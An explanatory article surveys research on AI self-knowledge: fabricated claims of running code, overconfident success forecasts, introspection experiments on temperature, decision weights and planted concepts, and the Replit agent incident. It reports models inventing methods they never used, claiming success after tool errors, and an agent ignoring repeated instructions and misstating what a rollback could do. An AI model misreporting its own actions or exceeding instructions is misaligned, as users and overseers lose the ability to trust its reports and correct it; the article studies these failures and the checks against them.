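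Ordinary training text could produce the same behaviour without any faulty reward. Programmers who answer questions online often write that they ran the code and give the output, and most of them did run it. A model can learn to write this in the right place without learning that somebody has to run the code first.

Another proposed cause is that the model no longer has the reasoning behind its earlier answers. When a user asks how the model found a number, it has to come up with a method, and running a program is a plausible one.

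### When earlier reasoning disappears

Whether a model can reread its reasoning from earlier turns depends on the service. Anthropic documents the default for each of its models.

| Reasoning from earlier turns | Claude models |
|---|---|
| Kept | Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models |
| Removed | Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 |

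Developers can change the default in either direction, so two apps built on the same model may differ. While the model is working with a tool, the developer has to return the model's reasoning along with the tool's result, so the model can still read why it started a search when the results come in. Where the API removes old reasoning, it does so only once the user sends a new message, and the model can no longer read it after that.

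Suppose the user's 120-page report gives this year's average waiting times for four of five regions: 42, 45, 48 and 53 days. The fifth region's figure is missing, but an appendix gives its average for last year, 37 days. The user has three requests.

| Turn | Request | What the model writes in its reasoning | What the user sees |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average for all five regions | It fills the gap with last year's 37 days and calculates 225 / 5 | "45 days" |
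| 2 | A shorter heading for the chapter | It compares three headings | The chosen heading |
| 3 | How the model got 45 | It looks for an explanation | The explanation |

If the service keeps earlier reasoning, the model can find the step with last year's figure in its context and report it. If the service removes that reasoning, the model receives only the report, the user's messages and its own two answers. The four known figures average 47, so the obvious explanation, that 45 is their average, is wrong.

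The model then has to reconstruct a method. It might calculate that an average of 45 across five regions requires a total of 225 and that the four known figures add up to 188, so the missing one must be 37. If it finds 37 in the appendix, it will give the correct explanation. But another company's model could do the same with the same text, so the explanation would not be evidence of privileged access. The model might equally well write that it weighted the regions by population or ran a script, and its context contains no record of the calculation to contradict either claim.

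A developer can test this by running the three turns several times with the model's earlier reasoning kept, and several times with it removed. If the model mentions last year's figure nearly every time when the reasoning is kept but only sometimes when it is removed, its accurate explanations come mostly from rereading the text. The reasoning text may still be incomplete, because a model can do part of a calculation in its activations without writing it down.

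Missing reasoning explains why a model can't recall its method, but not why it invents one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. It also doesn't explain a false claim in the model's first answer, before the service has removed anything. Anthropic's API keeps tool calls and their results when it removes reasoning, so a model that had run a script would normally still see the call. The absence of a call is therefore a sign that the model ran nothing, but the model has to notice that absence, and the models in AbsenceBench were poor at noticing what was missing. Some harnesses also clear old tool results to free space, in which case the model can't conclude much from a missing result.

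### Forecasts of success

Before assigning a task, a user may ask the model whether it can do it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) compared models' predictions of their own success with their actual results in three experiments.

In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. In separate runs, they attempted the tasks. The researchers switched off written reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before giving its forecast. They measured overconfidence as

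average forecast − share of tasks solved

They also measured how well the forecasts separated the tasks a model solved from those it failed. This measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it solves half the tasks, and forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of those and an 80% chance on each of the rest. Its AUROC is 1, because the forecasts separate the two groups perfectly. But its average forecast is 85%, which is 35 percentage points above its actual success rate of 50%.

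Every model was overconfident, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't require self-knowledge, because some programming tasks look hard to anyone, including a different model.

The second experiment attached money to the forecasts. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for solving a task and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and ran 512 such sequences. After each accepted task, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and the record stayed in its context. If *p* is the chance of success, the average profit from accepting is

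*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

A model that puts its chance of success at 70% expects to gain 40 cents on average, but if its real chance is 50%, it will gain nothing on average. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, and that bad decisions came from inaccurate forecasts. The stated forecasts also predicted what the models went on to do, which suggests that they reflected what the models expected.

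Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It had become more selective without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its forecasts were already good enough for this to increase its profit. If a model accepts half of its offers and solves 65% of those, it makes 0.5 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = $0.15 per offer, compared with nothing if it accepts everything. A perfect forecaster would make $0.50.

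No model lost its overconfidence completely, even after failing about half the tasks in its own record. But nine offers are few, and Daniel Oppenheimer, who studied chatbots' confidence in other tasks, speculates in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that a chatbot might do better after thousands or millions of trials.

In the third experiment, which used longer tasks, five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully. Most models' forecasts did not improve as they gathered information about a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much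 less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' forecasts became better at separating success from failure, then worse than they were at the start. The models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which made these easier to tell apart from tasks they went on to fail. Confidence on the failed tasks rose slowly but kept rising, so the gap closed again. A user who asks such a model how a failing task is going will hear more optimism late in the task than early on. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

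The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may forecast better, especially if the trend among the Claude models has continued. The study also had no human results for the same tasks, so it doesn't show that programmers would have done better.

An overconfident model's reports of low confidence can still be useful. Carnegie Mellon University's article advises users not to trust an answer when the model admits low confidence in it. Suppose a model solves half its tasks, and forecasts a chance of success below 50% for 20% of the tasks it fails but only 5% of those it solves. A low forecast then means an 80% chance of failure, while a high forecast means only a 54% chance of success, slightly above the 50% the user could have assumed without a forecast.

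### Tasks the models set themselves

Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks for the models, whereas Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, had each model write its own. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote 450 tasks they considered feasible and 450 they considered infeasible, all close to the limit of what they could do. Each model later received 400 tasks of each kind and either answered or declined with a reason.

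Claude 3.5 Sonnet's examples of feasible tasks included writing a story of exactly 200 words in which every third word is an adjective, every fourth has two syllables, every seventh is a compound and no word repeats. Its examples of infeasible tasks included writing the full technical specification of an engine for flight at seven times the speed of sound.

The models agreed with their earlier judgements 71% to 78% of the time on average, and 80% at best. For an infeasible task, agreement also required giving the same reason. The results show disagreement in at least 20% of cases, although the paper's abstract can be read as saying that models were unsure of their abilities more than 80% of the time.

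To find the direction of the errors, Kale and Nadadur calculated a score they call confidence balance:

*CB* = (*O* − *C*) / max(*O*, *C*)

*O* is the share of supposedly feasible tasks that the model later declined, and *C* is the share of supposedly infeasible tasks that it later answered. A positive score means the model mostly overstated its abilities when it wrote the tasks, and a negative score means it mostly understated them.

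| Kind of limit | Average confidence balance |
|---|---:|
| Ability, such as expertise or complexity | +0.90 |
| Ethics | +0.61 |
| Dates and training cutoff | +0.26 |
| Missing or incoherent context | −0.35 |
| Vague or disputed questions | −0.38 |

On questions of ability, the models erred in the same direction as in Barkan and colleagues' experiments. When context was missing, the models more often answered tasks they had earlier called impossible. Kale and Nadadur suggest that the models filled the gaps from their training data.

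The score shows the direction of the errors but not how common they are. If *C* is zero, then *CB* is 1 whether the model declined 1% of the tasks it had called feasible or all of them. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 1 on ability, but the study's other figures imply that they declined about 18%, 46% and 55% of such tasks, respectively.

The study also measured consistency rather than success. An attempt counted as agreement that the task was feasible, even if the answer was wrong. If Claude had written a 200-word story that broke half the rules, the study would still have counted the task as within its abilities. When a model declined a task, its first judgement may have been right. All five models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

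### Lists, documentation, trials and logs

The simplest remedy for a model's false claims about its tools is to list the tools in its context. Most harnesses already do this, because a model needs a tool's definition to call it. A tester can check whether the model uses the list by removing the code tool and asking again whether the model can run code. If the model still says "yes", its answer isn't based on the list.

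A tool list doesn't cover everything the product can do. Replit's documentation, for example, describes a rollback button that the user presses. An agent with no rollback tool would be right to say that it can't perform the rollback itself, but wrong to conclude that the user can't either. Anthropic also describes how some harnesses save space by withholding tool definitions until the model searches for them. In such a harness, a model that reports having no suitable tool may not have searched yet.

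Documentation can fill this gap if the model reads the right part of it. After the incident, Replit began forcing its agent to search the company's documentation, which would probably have prevented the false claim in July 2025. But the current page on rollbacks lists database contents among the things a saved state preserves, and explains only further down that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. The instructions for restoring a production database are on another page. An agent whose search returned only one of the passages about rollbacks could wrongly promise that a rollback will restore the database, or wrongly conclude that the data can't be recovered. The agent should name the page it relied on so that the user can read the rest.

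Trying the action is the most direct check. It is worth doing when

*q* × *V* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the model is wrong to call the action impossible, *V* is the value of success and *c* is the cost of trying. If rebuilding a database would take 100 hours and there is a 5% chance that the agent is wrong, a trial is worth up to five hours. Pressing a rollback button takes a few minutes.

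Trying a rollback can also do damage, because it discards all later changes to the code, and to the database if the user includes it. Replit lets users return to the later version, but only until they make new changes. Restoring a copy is safer, and practising on a test project before anything has gone wrong is safer still, because a failed attempt there does no harm.

Some protections don't depend on the model's account. Replit separated development databases from production ones and restricted the agent to development databases by default, so a wrong belief about rollbacks can do less harm. It also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, though SaaStr doubts that this is a true code freeze. Lemkin's eleven warnings had shown that instructions in the context were not enough, whereas a harness can block changes even if the agent ignores its instructions.

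The operator can use a record of past results to correct a model's forecasts of its own success. If the forecasts average 80% and the model solves 50% of similar tasks, subtracting 30 percentage points corrects the average. This doesn't make the model better at telling which tasks it will fail, and the operator has to measure the correction again whenever the model or the kind of task changes.

Claims about a model's past actions should be based on a log that the harness writes, not on the model's own summary. The log should record each tool call with its time and result, including errors, because a model may report success even after a tool returns an error. It also has to be stored outside the project, so that a rollback to restore a deleted database doesn't also erase the record of who deleted it.

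## Sampling temperature, decision weights and planted concepts

A log can record which tools a model called, but neither the log nor the model's input records how heavily the model weighed one fact against another when it chose an answer. To test a model's reports about hidden values like this, researchers set the value themselves or measure it from the model's behaviour, then compare it with the model's answer. To test for privileged access, they also compare it with another model's answer.

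### A setting applied after the last layer

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model computes a score *z*<sub>*i*</sub> for each possible next token *i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, where *T* is the temperature:

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*)

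Suppose a model has written "Elephants are" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | Probability at *T* = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| large | 2 | 86.7% | 56.3% |
| gentle | 1 | 11.7% | 28.9% |
| musical | 0 | 1.6% | 14.8% |

A low temperature favours the most likely word, and raising it makes unlikely words more probable. The formula uses the scores that the model's last layer outputs, so the temperature has no effect on the activations that produced those scores. It can affect later activations only through the words the software picks. A model therefore has to infer its temperature from its own text. In the example, the word "musical" would be a useful clue because it is about nine times as likely at a temperature of 1.5 as at 0.5.

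Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested whether Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 could report its sampling temperature. When they asked it for an estimate, it usually replied that it had none, and some replies confused sampling temperature with body temperature. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high".

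Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the report. They don't count another Gemini model's account of how it wrote a poem. That account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way to do, and the model was probably imitating human writers. They chose the temperature examples to illustrate a concept, and they note that the model's judgements were not always right.

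Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

The researchers also gave each sentence and its prompt to the other models. A model judged its own temperature no better than the others did, and none of the judgements beat chance. In principle, a model could have an advantage, because the clue is how unlikely each word was *for that model*, and another model would have assigned different probabilities. The results give no sign that the models used this clue. But since none of the models could do the task, the comparison provides little evidence about a model that could do it.

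### Weights learned from examples

Training can change how a model makes decisions without describing the change in words. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether models can report how much weight they give each feature when choosing between two options.

They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The character picks the option with the higher total

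Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of attribute *i*, and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area, and the condos are equal in other respects. If condo A has values of 0.9 and 0.8, it scores 72 − 48 = 24. If condo B has values of 0.5 and 0.2, it scores 40 − 12 = 28. Macbeth picks B, the smaller condo with the lower ceilings, which common sense would not have predicted.

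The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights behind those choices. They had each model make 5,000 new choices and used these to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. None of the model's own choices were in the context, so it couldn't work out the answer from them.

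In a second round, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guesses by the original model, without fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| After learning the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
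| New kinds of decision, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| New kinds of decision, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

The original models' guesses were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so common sense can't explain the correlations of .54 and .50. The reports were still far from exact. At a correlation of .54, they account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (.54² = .29), and at .74, about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found in people at about .80.

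The last two rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. In those cases, the models relied on ordinary preferences that nobody had trained into them, for example when deciding which of two cereals Jean Valjean would choose. Another model could guess many of these preferences, and the training may have partly taught the models to express such guesses as numbers.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Learning Macbeth's choices might also have taught a model to state the matching weights without inspecting how it decides. One test would be to change the choices another way, such as by altering the activations, and see whether the reported weights change too.

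### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their answer to a prompt, such as its second character, without giving the answer. After fine-tuning on such questions, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model fine-tuned on the same facts about the first. Privileged access should produce this kind of advantage, but Comșa and Shanahan describe the effect as small and limited to short tasks.

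A model could get this advantage by working out its answer internally and then picking out the second character. Plunkett and colleagues consider this a very limited kind of introspection because it doesn't require the model to know why it gives the answer.

Three of the researchers behind the temperature study raise another objection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model may predict itself well because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If so, it should predict a near-copy almost as well. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting values. For pairs of sentences such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, they measured each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned:

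Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

They then asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and compared its answers with its own Δ and with those of the other models. After accounting for similarity between models, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected. These models had not been trained to predict their own behavior, while those in *Looking Inward* had, so both results could be right.

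Users often have the more practical question of whether changing the prompt would change the answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on such questions in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 tries and Gemini in all 10. When asked, both models predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

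A high score on such questions can be meaningless. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how far each model beat a simple rule based on that model's most common or average result. The models had some skill but could improve a lot, and stronger models did not always do better.

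Some errors seem to come from models predicting what programmers usually do. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use one of Python's built-in functions in a short program, reasoning that the usual solution calls for one, but it did so in only one of five attempts.

Training improved the scores of three open models. In some tests, however, Qwen3-8B predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama itself did, which is evidence against privileged access. That evidence isn't uniform, because one pair of models had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

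Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a program with a function that returned a random number from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 tries, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 tries.

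After training on such experiments, two Qwen models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the training taught the models about the behaviour, but the results showed no sign of privileged access.

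Access to three tools that describe a model's activations didn't improve Opus 4.8's predictions as an outsider either. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between the two.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain the causes in their own words. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record taught it some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

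### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey avoided clues in the text by changing a model's activations instead of its input. To plant the concept "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". Lindsey then added the difference, which represents what is specific to dust, to the model's activations in a new conversation. In the prompt for that conversation, Lindsey explained that someone might plant a thought this way and asked whether the model detected one.

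A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought and named it correctly, in coherent text, before using the concept's name for any other reason. When the concept was planted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The publicly available Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%.

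At these rates, a model's report that a thought was planted is much more reliable than its report that none was. Suppose an experimenter plants a concept in half of the trials, and the model detects 20% of the planted concepts with no false alarms. Every "yes" is correct, but 44% of the "no" answers are wrong.

Lindsey tested whether planting a concept simply made the model more likely to answer "yes" by asking unrelated questions to which the normal answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But detection depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

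In some failures, the concept still affected the model. With "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting anything in one reply and added that the ocean remained calm. Even the successful replies contained details that the experiment couldn't test, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense".

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also planted "bread" in the model's activations for the earlier sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and make up a reason for it. Its claim about intention therefore depended on its earlier activations.

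Lindsey also found that models can influence their activations when asked, for example, to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. Aoki and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the prompt didn't reveal what the model had to change. Four open models repeated a fixed sentence 50 times while trying to raise a score calculated from their activations. The models showed some control in a few settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

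### Detecting a change or noticing something odd

In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations have been changed" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues argue that the results therefore can't show which of these the model detected. They added trials in which the prompt, not a change to its activations, pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported these as changes to their activations, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers had no access to the activations of Lindsey's Claude models, and those models might have done better.

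Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. One set of labels largely separated moral actions ("I told my baby I loved her when she cried") from immoral ones (the same sentence with "hated" instead of "loved"), a distinction a model can learn from the sentences alone. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

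Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task to answer such objections in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. The model receives ten labelled words. The researchers plant a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text, and the model has to name the position or answer "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't use earlier parts of its reply as clues. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

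| Model | Correct position when a concept was planted | "None" when nothing was planted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. The models did much better, but the researchers had picked the layer, strength and concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the rates don't apply to concepts in general. The rate of false alarms varied widely. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without a planted concept.

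In another control, the researchers printed the concept word at one of the positions instead of planting the concept. The models rarely identified that position, which suggests that they weren't just reacting to odd text. But one printed word may have a weaker effect than the prompts that Singh and colleagues used.

Zou and colleagues then traced the reports to particular *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. Pointing the router heads at a different position usually made the model report that position. Resetting the gate heads to their normal output made the model more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads still carried the location. A model can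 therefore report no change even when it contains the information that one occurred.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as introspection. For Zou and colleagues, noticing an internal anomaly is enough if the report depends on it in the right way. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state *as* its own state. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. Its reports could be accurate without any such representation. The distinction matters for theories of machine self-awareness, but the program would still serve a user who wanted a warning about altered activations well.

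### Reports that follow a tool's description

A few words in the context can change a model's account of its state. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each tool call, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings as outputs and does not assume that feelings lie behind them.

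In some runs, the models had a tool that supposedly cleared internal caches and reset their "processing state". It only returned a message saying the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool for checking the system's status had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the supposed reset but didn't change after a status check.

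The tool's description alone could produce the effect. When Szeider kept the description but replaced the message with a more neutral one, the ratings fell by 1.29 points. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an instruction in the system prompt to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

Szeider allows that the description might change something inside a model, which the rating then accurately reflects. Even then, the rating would be a poor guide to how the task was going. Part of the drop may also simply be due to when the models used the tool. The description advised them to use it when they noticed elevated strain, and an unusually high rating is often followed by a lower one anyway.

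### Rules a model follows but doesn't list

Developers often train models to follow rules, and asking a model for its rules would be a convenient way to check the training. Agarwal (2026) tested this method in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* by training Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned from recipes with these ingredients replaced, and another learned from a reward that increased with the number of banned ingredients it left out. Agarwal tested both on 100 new dishes.

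| Test | Before training | Trained on corrected recipes | Trained with a reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left out all five when listing what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it named as ones it would avoid (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Included at least one when listing what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Both versions followed the rule about 90% of the time but hardly ever stated it. Supplementing the corrected recipes with 20 examples that listed the banned ingredients didn't help.

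The last row suggests an explanation. Training had made the models less likely to write these words in any context, even when describing a professional chef's recipe. A model that avoids the word "garlic" will have trouble naming garlic as something it avoids. The score of 0.48 before training isn't evidence of self-knowledge either, because the model had no ban to report yet.

The model did much better on concrete questions. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would use for a dish, its answer correctly predicted whether it would avoid each banned ingredient 87.8% of the time. A rule based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. An auditor would learn more by asking this model what it would put in a particular dish than by asking it to list its rules.

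### Questions about an uploaded file

Most facts about input handling are even harder for a model to report than its decision weights, because, like the temperature, they depend on software outside the model. But whether footnote 14 of the user's 120-page report affected the summary depends on the model's own processing. The user might ask, "Would your summary of the waiting times change without footnote 14?" GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got a similar question wrong about a single misleading statement, so deleting the note and comparing the summaries is a safer test. If the report has hundreds of notes, the model's predictions may still help the user decide which ones to test first.

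A model's statement that nothing seemed wrong with a file is weak evidence that the file came through intact. Opus 4.1 missed about four in five planted concepts, even though the prompt had explained what to look for. The rate may be quite different for garbled tables, but a model can clearly fail to report a change that affects its processing.

Tool descriptions could mislead a model about a file, as Szeider's reset tool misled a model about its own strain. If a tool is described as reading the complete document but returns only the first 50 pages, the model may report that it read everything. A developer can test for this by changing the description to "reads part of the document" while returning the same pages. If the model's answer changes, it is relying on the description.

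Developers could also train models to report on their input by converting the same file with and without its footnotes, asking the model whether it received footnotes, and rewarding correct answers. The gains that Plunkett and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues achieved suggest this training could work on new files.
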